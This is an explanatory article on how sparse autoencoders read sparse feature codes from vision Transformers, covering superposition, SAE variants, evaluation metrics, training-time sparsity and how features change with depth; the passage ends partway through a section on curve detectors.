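# Sparse feature codes in vision Transformers: how they form during training and how they are used

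## What is a sparse feature code, and how is it read from a vision Transformer?

A vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector of a few hundred to about a thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers until they can be used for a task such as naming the object in the picture. Few of the numbers in a vector have a recognisable meaning on their own. A sparse feature code describes the same vector with a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry stands for one feature, and the nonzero entries show which features are active and how strongly. A small separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns the features from the ViT's vectors, without labels.

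Most SAE research is on fully trained networks. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) instead trained SAEs on copies of a ViT saved at many points during its training. Their network, a ViT-Tiny, has 12 layers and vectors of only 192 numbers, and its small size makes the path of an image easy to trace.

### From an image to 197 vectors

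*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the Transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, to pieces of images with as few changes as possible. The version used by Järve and colleagues splits each image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch has 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 192 numbers called a patch token. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token because the token would not otherwise record where the patch was in the image.

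The sequence starts with an extra vector, the CLS token (for "classification"), which doesn't represent any patch. It is the same for every image before the first layer, so any information it later holds about the image must come from the patch tokens.

The 197 vectors then go through the layers, each of which has two steps. The first is attention. For every token, each of several attention heads computes a set of weights over all the tokens, positive and summing to one, and uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens; a linear map then combines the results of the heads. The second step is a feedforward layer (also called an MLP), a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with MSA for attention and LN for a normalisation that gives each vector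 a standard scale, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

The addition at the end of each formula matters most for studying features. Each step adds to a token's vector rather than overwriting it, so after 12 layers the vector equals the initial embedding plus 24 contributions. This running total is called the residual stream. The course notes of Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the stream as a "communication channel" between the parts of the network. A direction that layer 3 adds can still be present at layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. The vectors also have the same number of entries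 at every layer, which makes it possible to compare features at different depths.

After the last layer, a classification head computes one score per class from the CLS token alone. Larger ViTs have the same design. Among Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models, Base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, Large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024, and Huge has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280.

### Why not look at single neurons?

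One way to find out what such a vector contains is to take its numbers one at a time and collect the images that make each one large. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, in which one neuron fires for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. Some neurons in image networks come close to this, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

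The residual stream presents a more basic difficulty, because there is no particular reason for any one of its coordinates to mean anything. Inside a feedforward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the individual coordinates a special status. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. The residual stream has no such function. Multiplying every vector in it by an invertible matrix, and building the inverse into all the weights that take the stream as input, would give a network with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. The normalisation step in a real Transformer breaks this symmetry slightly, but Elhage and colleagues still list the residual stream as a standard example of a space without a privileged basis.

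*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* directly compares SAE features with raw neurons. Its raters judged 640 visualisations per layer, a random mixture of the two, without knowing which was which. They found the SAE features easier to interpret at every layer, and so did 16 participants from outside the field. This is decent evidence that people can describe SAE features more easily than neurons, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, since a rater only had to find a plausible pattern.

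### The linear representation hypothesis

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, the natural alternative is a direction, that is, a particular weighted combination of all the coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis makes this precise. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it as follows. A vector $a$ with $d$ numbers satisfies the hypothesis if there is a dictionary $D$ of $c$ unit-length directions, called atoms, and a list of coefficients $z$ such that $a = zD$, under three conditions:

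$$c \gg d, \qquad \max_{i \neq j} |D_i D_j^\top| \le \varepsilon, \qquad |\mathrm{supp}(z)| \le k \ll c .$$

There are many more atoms than dimensions. Any two atoms are nearly orthogonal, meaning their dot product is close to zero. Each vector has at most $k$ nonzero coefficients.

The conditions depend on each other, and it is easy to see how by trying to get a coefficient back out. The simplest method is to take the dot product of $a$ with atom $i$. The result is

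$$a D_i^\top = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \, D_j D_i^\top .$$

The first term is the coefficient we want, and the sum is interference from the other active atoms. Each term in the sum is small because the atoms are nearly orthogonal, and there are few terms because the code is sparse. The network can therefore use more atoms than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly orthogonal directions, but they point out that the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $d$. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. If eight features of equal strength are active and their atoms overlap at random, the interference on a ninth feature is around a tenth of their strength, which a simple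 threshold can remove. Whether training should be expected to produce superposition is a separate question.

"Linear" describes only the step from features to vector. The step from pixels to features can be highly nonlinear, and for something like a dog's snout it surely is. The definition also leaves $\varepsilon$ and $k$ open, so a real network will satisfy it to some degree. Fel and colleagues therefore adopt it as a working baseline, not as an established fact.

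### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly true of a layer, we still have to learn the dictionary's atoms and the coefficients together from examples. This problem is called dictionary learning, and sparse coding is a classical method for it. The tool used now is the sparse autoencoder. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025), Makhzani and Frey first used modern sparse autoencoders in 2013 to learn representations of images, other researchers then applied them to word embeddings and language models, and the method returned to vision from there.

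To train an SAE, one freezes the ViT, runs many images through it, and stores the vectors $x$ from one chosen layer. The SAE then learns to rebuild these vectors by way of a sparse code $z$. In its basic form it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects one feature and yields a single number, the feature's pre-activation, and the ReLU function sets negative pre-activations to zero. The second formula is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is an atom, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of atoms weighted by the code, plus a constant. For Järve and colleagues, $x$ has 192 entries and $z$ has 960. A feature here is one unit of the trained SAE together with its direction (many papers say "latent").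 Järve and colleagues stress that a feature need not have a meaning a person can name.

The main part of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. This term alone would not make the code sparse, since 960 numbers can easily hold a copy of 192. The SAE also needs a way to limit the number of active features, and SAE variants differ mainly in how they do this.

The ReLU SAE that Stevens and colleagues train on patch tokens adds a penalty $\lambda \|z\|_1$, the sum of all activations times a constant. This penalty has two side effects. The first is that the SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by shrinking the code and lengthening the atoms. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) note in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual remedy is to hold the atoms at unit length. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the penalty pulls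 every active feature towards zero, including those that belong in the code. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, this makes the activations systematically too small.

Gao and colleagues therefore use a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error. The drawback is that every vector gets $k$ features, regardless of how much there is to describe.

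BatchTopK, proposed by Bussmann and colleagues, lets the number of active features vary between vectors. It keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ vectors, so $k$ becomes an average. On the language model GPT-2 Small, their SAE used a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, because otherwise an image's code would depend on which other images were processed with it. Bussmann and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same average sparsity on two language models, but they did not test whether people find the features equally interpretable. Järve and colleagues use BatchTopK on ViTs, as do Fel and colleagues.

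### An example in the plane

All of this fits into two dimensions. Take three unit atoms at 120 degrees to each other,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87),$$

and let the encoder use the atoms themselves as detectors, with all biases at zero. The vector to encode is $x = (1.5, 0.2)$. Its dot products with the atoms are 1.5, −0.58 and −0.92. If the SAE allows one active feature, the code is $(1.5, 0, 0)$, the reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$, and the squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

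Suppose a ReLU SAE with $\lambda = 0.2$ also uses only the first atom. The penalty shrinks the activation to 1.4, the value that minimises error plus penalty, and the squared error rises to 0.05. Gao and colleagues object to this shrinkage.

Allowing two active features in the TopK version changes nothing, because the other two pre-activations are negative. Yet an exact code with two features exists, since 1.62 of $d_1$ plus 0.23 of $d_2$ gives $(1.5, 0.2)$. The detector for $d_2$ stays inactive because the two atoms overlap, with a dot product of −0.5. The strong first feature therefore contributes −0.81 to the second pre-activation, which outweighs the 0.23 from the second feature itself. This is the interference term from the formula above, and it is severe here even though no three directions in a plane can have smaller overlaps. A better detector for the second feature would be $(0,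 1.15)$, which is perpendicular to $d_1$ and returns exactly 0.23. This detector is not parallel to $d_2$, which shows why SAEs learn the encoder and the decoder as separate matrices.

Adding a second vector, $(-4, 0)$, shows how BatchTopK differs from TopK. Its dot products are −4, 2 and 2, and the limit is one feature per vector on average. TopK gives each vector one feature, for a total squared error of 12.04. BatchTopK gives the second vector two features, because its two activations of 2 are larger than the first vector's 1.5. The total error falls to 6.29, but the first vector is left with an empty code. BatchTopK selects by activation size across the batch, so long vectors can leave short ones with fewer features.

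### How to tell a good SAE from a bad one

The first two numbers to look at in any SAE are the dictionary size and L0, the average number of active features per token. Both vary enormously between studies of ViTs. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) published a large collection of SAEs for two families of ViT in *Prisma*, and the table compares some of them with the SAEs from the two BatchTopK studies.

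| Source | Network | Length of vector | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Järve and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, supervised | 192 | 960 | 32 | CLS |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2-B | 768 | 32,000 | 8 | all |
| Joseph and colleagues, TopK | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 768 | 49,152 | 64 | CLS |
| Joseph and colleagues, ReLU | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 768 | 49,152 | 718 to 2,068, by layer | all |

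The third number is explained variance, the share of the variation among the vectors that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. An SAE that always returned the average would score zero. Fel and colleagues report more than 88% with eight active features per token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepts an SAE for a given layer only if it leaves less than 15% unexplained.

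Explained variance means little without L0. In the last layer of CLIP, one of the ReLU SAEs of Joseph and colleagues explains 98.4% of the variance, but it uses about 1,400 active features per token in a space of 768 dimensions. Since 768 independent directions are enough to represent any vector in that space exactly, this code is hardly sparse in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, even though 97% of its entries are zero. Joseph and colleagues consider whether visual information is denser than text or whether training methods from language models suit vision badly, but they leave the question open. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which a dictionary of unlimited size stores a separate atom for every possible vector and reconstructs each one perfectly with one active feature, without finding any structure.

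Some features never fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, counts a feature as dead if it stays at zero across the whole evaluation set, while Gao and colleagues call it dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Dead features leave the dictionary with fewer usable features than its nominal size. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

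A stricter test replaces the original vector in the network with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the network performs. The result depends heavily on what that performance is compared with. When Gao and colleagues ran this test with their largest SAE on GPT-4, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the vector to zero. But the modified GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

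### Which networks, and which tokens

An SAE can only find what the network learned in training, and studies of ViT features often use networks trained in one of three ways. In supervised classification, the network learns from labelled images to give the correct class the highest score. The ViT-Tiny of Järve and colleagues learned the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection this way and reached 72.55% accuracy. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned images, so that an image and its own caption receive similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. DINOv2 learns from a very large set of images without labels or captions by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that sees a different view of the same image.

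The researcher must also decide which tokens to give the SAE. Patch tokens suit questions about where something is in the image, and Stevens and colleagues use them for that reason among others. Järve and colleagues use only the CLS token. They argue that information about the whole image leaks into patch tokens, which makes it hard to interpret a patch feature as purely local, and that ViTs may process CLS and patch tokens differently. They acknowledge that in a picture with several objects, the CLS token represents the main object well but represents the others less well than the patches covering them do.

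The choice also affects how to interpret results from different depths. The CLS token starts out identical for every image and gradually gathers information about the image. In Joseph and colleagues' TopK SAEs for the CLS token of CLIP, only about 5 to 7% of the 49,152 features ever fire in layers 1 to 4 (counting from 0), compared with more than 93% from layer 8 onwards. Layer 0 is an exception, at 47%. Still, a CLS dictionary from an early layer usually has far less variety to describe than one from a late layer, and some of the difference between them will come from how much information about the image has reached the token by that layer.

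## Why would training produce activations made of sparse features?

A TopK SAE returns a sparse code for any vector by design, so the code is informative about the ViT only if the ViT's vectors really are sums of a few directions from a large set. The usual training losses reward correct labels or matching captions and contain no term for sparsity.

The shortage of dimensions and the way gradient descent moves vectors are both theoretical reasons to expect such vectors anyway. A direct count also found very few active neurons in trained Transformers. Each of these three supports a different part of the linear representation hypothesis, and none supports all of it.

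### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It works like an SAE in reverse, squeezing a long sparse list of numbers into a short vector and then trying to recover the list. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has only $m < n$ dimensions and computes

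$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance, meaning how much an error on it costs.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity $S$. When all features are always active, the model stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

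To see why the ReLU matters, take the linear version first. Its loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls when the model represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In a linear model, adding a feature that overlaps with others always raises the second sum by at least as much as it lowers the first. A ReLU changes this by removing the interference completely when only one feature is active and its overlap with another is negative. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

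In the smallest case, a model has one dimension for two equally important features. It can store them in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read them out as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. When only one feature is active, the readout is perfect. When both are active, the smaller value is read out as zero and the larger one is too small by the same amount, for an average squared error of 1/3. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, both are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$. The model could instead store one feature perfectly and always output the average for the other, with an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$.

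At $p = 0.1$, sharing gives a loss of 0.003, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.031. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. Sparsity favors superposition because a collision requires two active features, so the loss from sharing falls with the square of $p$, while the loss from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to $p$.

Elhage and colleagues trained models on this case while varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. They found that the model switches abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, making the features share the dimension, and giving the dimension to the extra feature alone. They also tried features that occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals. The toy model tends to make such features orthogonal. If it has too few dimensions for that, it gives them nearby directions, and with even fewer dimensions it merges two of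 them into one direction that represents their sum. If a ViT did this with fur and ears, an SAE trained on its vectors probably could not separate them.

### Allocated capacity

It helps to have a number for how much of a dimension a feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity allocated to feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

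where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality". It equals 1 for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others. A feature with no direction at all gets 0 by convention.

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 each have capacity $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. If we read the first feature by taking the dot product with its direction, we get $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$. When the two features are independent and have equal variance, $x_1$ accounts for 80% of the result's variance. Two opposite vectors in one dimension have capacity 1/2 each, and the three atoms at 120 degrees in the earlier planar example have 2/3 each.

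The capacities of the features in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. The three atoms reach this limit in the plane (3 × 2/3 = 2), while the two vectors at cosine 0.5 use only 1.6 of their 2 dimensions and could be moved apart. Scherlis and colleagues therefore treat training as a way of dividing limited capacity among features. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if the last bit of that capacity still reduces the loss by more than this, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

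They solve this exactly for a model that has to compute something, namely a weighted sum of squares $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than inputs. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (\|W_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 ,$$

where $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. A large $k$ makes errors on individual features expensive relative to interference, so sharing pays. For $k \le 3$ it never does. A normally distributed input has $k = 3$ exactly. If the input is instead zero 90% of the time and normally distributed otherwise, with the same variance overall, $k$ rises to 30, and features whose importance differs by a factor of up to 14.5 can share dimensions. So the argument doesn't depend on the toy model's particular task of storing a list and recovering it.

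Both models assume sparse features and show what a network does with them, so they are not evidence that a ViT's features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, which seems reasonable for patch tokens. Another argument applies to the CLS token of a classifier. ViT-Tiny has to tell 1,000 classes apart with 192 numbers, and each image has only one correct label. If the network had a separate feature for every class, those features would be very sparse and would have to overlap. But it could also build its class scores from a smaller set of shared properties, so this argument is suggestive at best.

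Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy model. They are especially cautious about the pentagons and other regular shapes, which they suspect are partly peculiar to that model. The safer conclusion is that if a ViT has more useful features than dimensions, and these features are rarely active together, then storing them with some overlap is a good solution.

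Training does not necessarily find a good solution, or find it early. In a brief look at the toy model during training, the same researchers saw features jump between different capacities, with a drop in the loss at each jump. With six correlated features and three dimensions, the model first learned a linear solution, much like principal component analysis, then moved to a better nonlinear one. The researchers did not settle whether superposition generally appears early or late.

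### How gradient descent moves a feature and its readout

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) follow individual gradient steps. They designed their feature-reader model to study how networks forget old tasks, but its equations also describe learning on a single task.

The model's activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors, $a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$, where $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ in image $x$. A single readout vector $w$ produces the prediction $\hat{y} = w \cdot a(x)$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. Training adjusts $w$ and the vectors $\phi_i$.

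1. A small change in $\phi_i$ affects the prediction only through the term $f_i(x)\,(w \cdot \phi_i)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\phi_i$ is $(\hat{y} - y)\,f_i(x)\,w$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $(\hat{y} - y)\,a(x)$.
2. Write $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ for the alignment between the readout and feature $j$. The prediction becomes $\hat{y} = \sum_j \gamma_j f_j(x)$, which we substitute into both gradients.
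3. Average over the data. Let $\Sigma_{ij}$ be the average of $f_i f_j$, which measures how strongly two features are active together, and let $\beta_i$ be the average of $y f_i$, which measures how well feature $i$ predicts the target.

A gradient step of size $\eta$ then gives

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\, g_i\, w, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta \sum_i g_i\, \phi_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i .$$

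The feature vector moves along the readout, and the readout moves along a weighted sum of the feature vectors. Masip and colleagues summarise this as gradient descent pulling active features and the readout together, but that happens only when $g_i$ is negative, meaning that the feature predicts more of the target than the readout currently accounts for. When $g_i$ is positive, the two vectors move apart. A feature that predicts low values of the target ends up pointing against the readout, where it is just as useful for predicting the target.

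Suppose the only feature is active with strength 1 in a tenth of the images, and the target is 1 in those images and 0 in the rest. Then $\Sigma_{11} = \beta_1 = 0.1$. Start with $\phi = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, which are perpendicular, so the prediction is always 0. With $\eta = 1$, the first step gives $\phi = (1, 0.1)$ and $w = (0.1, 1)$. This raises their dot product from 0 to 0.2 and weakens the pull from 0.1 to 0.08. The pull disappears when the dot product reaches 1, where the prediction is correct.

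A feature that is never active has $\Sigma_{ij} = \beta_i = 0$ and doesn't move. A feature active in 1% of the images, with the target changed to match, starts with a tenth of the pull in the example, so under plain gradient descent rare features align with their readouts more slowly. The pull on feature $i$ is also weaker if another feature is active in the same images and the readout already uses it, because the sum in $g_i$ is then larger.

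ViT classifiers usually train with cross-entropy rather than squared error, and they have one readout $w_c$ for each class $c$. The rule keeps its form:

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta \sum_c \left( \mathbb{E}[p_c f_i] - \mathbb{E}[y_c f_i] \right) w_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If a snout feature is active in many pictures of terriers to which the network gives a low terrier score, its vector moves towards the terrier readout.

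The model gives a good reason for features to be directions that later parts of the network can read with a dot product, but not for them to be sparse. The activations $f_i(x)$ are fixed inputs, and the derivation would still hold if every feature were active in every image. Similarly, the solution to the linear version of the toy model of superposition did not depend on sparsity. The derivation also treats the feature vectors as free parameters, whereas in a real ViT, gradient descent changes weights that each affect many features at once, so a feature vector can't simply follow its own gradient.

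### Counting active neurons

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured sparsity by counting the active neurons inside the feedforward layers of Transformers. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, inactive neurons are exactly zero and easy to count. In ViT-B/16, only 6.3% of the neurons were nonzero for an average token, or about 190 of the 3,072 in each layer. In the language model T5-Base, the figure was 3.0%.

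The ViTs in the study used ReLU instead of the original design's GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that rarely gives exact zeros. This change lowered accuracy only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58% on ImageNet-21k, a dataset with about 21,000 classes. In BERT, the inputs to the neurons shifted towards negative values even with GeLU, so the effect is probably not limited to ReLU, although BERT is a language model rather than a ViT.

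Li and colleagues tracked the share of active neurons over the course of training in T5, not in a ViT. About half the neurons are active at the start, as expected with random weights. The share falls quickly, then levels off, ending at an average of 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. Dead neurons don't explain the decline, since every neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 fired for some tokens. About 93.5% of the neurons in that layer fired for fewer than one token in ten.

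ViTs develop sparse activations even without natural images or meaningful labels, so sparsity does not depend on the network capturing simple structure in the data with a few neurons at a time. When ViTs were trained with completely random labels, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active, and the same was true when random pixels replaced the images. The data do affect the degree of sparsity. In a third experiment, the network received a constant supply of new random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them. Some middle layers then had between 10% and 20% of their neurons active, still far below the initial 50%.

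This result should make us careful about treating sparsity as a sign of meaning, because a network trained on noise has sparse neurons even though its data contains no meaningful features, such as dogs' snouts, to represent.

Li and colleagues suspect the training process itself, and support this with a calculation for the first step. Let neuron $i$ have a positive input $p_i$ and add $p_i v_i$ to the output, where $v_i$ is its output weight vector. For squared error, the gradient with respect to $p_i$ is

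$$p_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(p_j)\; v_j \cdot v_i - v_i \cdot y .$$

When the output weights are random and independent with mean zero, the last two terms average to zero. The first term is positive, so gradient descent lowers $p_i$. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and reducing that noise reduces the error. A similar theorem holds for cross-entropy.

After the first step, the output weights depend on the targets, so the calculation no longer applies and can't explain why the share of active neurons stays low for the rest of training. It also doesn't predict which layers become sparse. In MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, the layers that mix information between patches kept more than half their neurons active. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because those layers are narrow. In small two-layer networks, larger learning rates gave sparser activations.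 This fits a concurrent theoretical paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose title attributes sparse features to stochastic gradient descent with large step sizes.

A ViT can classify images about equally well when every feedforward layer has to use a sparse code. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a ViT on ImageNet's 1,000 classes while keeping only the 128 largest activations in each feedforward layer, about 4% of the total. Accuracy was 74.83%, against 74.85% without the limit. A penalty that pushed the average share of active neurons down to 1.6% lowered accuracy to 73.21%.

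### From sparse neurons to the residual stream

Sparse activity in the feedforward layers does not prove that the residual stream is sparse too. Each feedforward layer outputs a sum of the vectors $v_i$ of its active neurons, so it adds a sparse combination of fixed directions to the stream, but these combinations accumulate across layers. ViT-B/16 has 12 feedforward layers with 36,864 neurons in total. If 6.3% of them are active, a token's final vector contains contributions from about 2,300 neurons, three times as many as it has dimensions. Attention also adds to the stream, and its averaging over tokens does not keep the number of active directions small.

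We can't determine whether activations are made of sparse features by counting zeros in the residual stream, because its coordinates are largely arbitrary. A vector with 768 nonzero entries may be a sum of five features or five hundred.

In Li and colleagues' paper, the closest thing to evidence about the stream's own vectors is a reference to research on neural collapse, which found that the last-layer vectors of trained classifiers have roughly one nonzero entry each after a suitable rotation. That finding applies to the end of a supervised network, and it can't hold literally for a ViT-Tiny with 1,000 classes, because its 192-dimensional vectors have only 192 axes under any rotation.

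For the layers in between, the evidence has to come from the SAE. Järve and colleagues chose the average of 32 active features, so the useful evidence is how accurately those features reconstruct the activation vector, and whether they do so better than they would for vectors with no sparse structure.

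## What do the features represent at different depths and under different training objectives?

In a fully trained ViT, features in the early layers mostly represent colours, lines and other small patterns, while features in the late layers mostly represent objects and their parts. The most detailed evidence comes from inspecting features one at a time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, each with 12 layers. It labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, which works out to 11 layers per network.

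### Labelling features by hand

Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most. This works badly in early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch, such as the corner of one tile in a photograph of a kitchen. The annotators therefore looked at the most strongly activating patches as well as the images. They also saw the images' class labels, which helped most with late layers.

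The annotators sorted the features into eleven categories. "Line", "shape", "colour" and "texture" cover patterns visible within a patch. "Object" covers concrete things, such as a dog's nose or the sky, and "semantic" covers consistent high-level ideas that may not fit into one word. Three more categories cover backgrounds, fixed positions in the image, and visual patterns that fit nowhere else. The last two are for failures. "Polysemantic" features respond to several unrelated things, and "uninterpretable" ones show no pattern. The annotators cross-checked each other's labels, but they acknowledge that other people might have sorted some features differently.

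In the same researchers' blind comparison with raw neurons, raters scored each visualisation 1 for interpretable, 0.5 for maybe or 0 for no. The SAE features generally scored lower in the middle layers than at either end of the network. The researchers found that many middle-layer features stood for things that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a perspective.

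It is unclear how much of this dip is due to the network itself. The method may work better for early and late layers, because a patch illustrates a local pattern well and a class label hints at what a late feature represents. Neither helps much with a feature for the relation between two objects. The SAEs could also be describing the middle layers less well, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

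### From corners to foreheads

One feature in layer 0 (the first layer) of the supervised ViT detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls inside a single patch. This makes sense because each patch token starts out with information about only its own 256 pixels. By layer 5, one feature fires for the foreheads of many animal species, even though they look different. Recognising a forehead requires information from the surrounding patches, which attention has had several layers to bring in.

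Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found the same progression without using SAEs or human annotators. They studied the 768 outputs, which they call neurons, of the feedforward layer in each of a ViT's 12 layers. For each neuron, they collected the images that activate it most and used CLIP, which can compare images with words, to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000 common English words. They kept only neurons whose match score was above the average for their layer, which left a little over 300 per layer.

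Colour words were the most common labels in the first layer but had almost disappeared by the last. Labels for textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while labels for objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels grew from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. The number of labelled neurons stayed roughly constant, so each label was repeated less often on average. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas a typical label in a late layer appeared only once or twice.

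The SAE results also suggest that variety increases with depth. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features per token to explain a fixed share of the variance, although the last two layers needed fewer.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the general trend is good evidence for it. The neuron labels are a weaker guide to which specific features exist, because these neurons are coordinates of vectors added to the residual stream, where single coordinates need not mean anything. Dorszewski and colleagues discard the poorly matched neurons to address this, but that leaves more than half of each layer unexamined. Their threshold also adapts to each layer, so their results can't confirm or refute the dip in interpretability in the middle layers. Their method also labels each neuron with an English word, so it can't produce descriptions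 such as "curve that opens downwards" or "left edge of the image".

The architecture of a ViT does not force its features to go from simple to complex, since its first layer can already combine information from the entire image. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small region, so it cannot detect a whole animal. Despite this difference, Dorszewski and colleagues found much the same order when they labelled the neurons of ResNet50, a convolutional network. They suggest that complex concepts need the nonlinear steps that only depth provides. This seems plausible because attention in layer 0 can gather information from every patch, but can only average what the patches contain at that point, which is mostly colour and local pattern.

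### Curves and positions

Curve detectors are among the best-known features of convolutional networks, and the annotators found them in the supervised ViT too. To test them, the researchers drew synthetic images with a curve in each patch, varying its angle and curvature. They recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle, across all patches and images. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together they covered all angles. Later layers build more complex curve features from these detectors.

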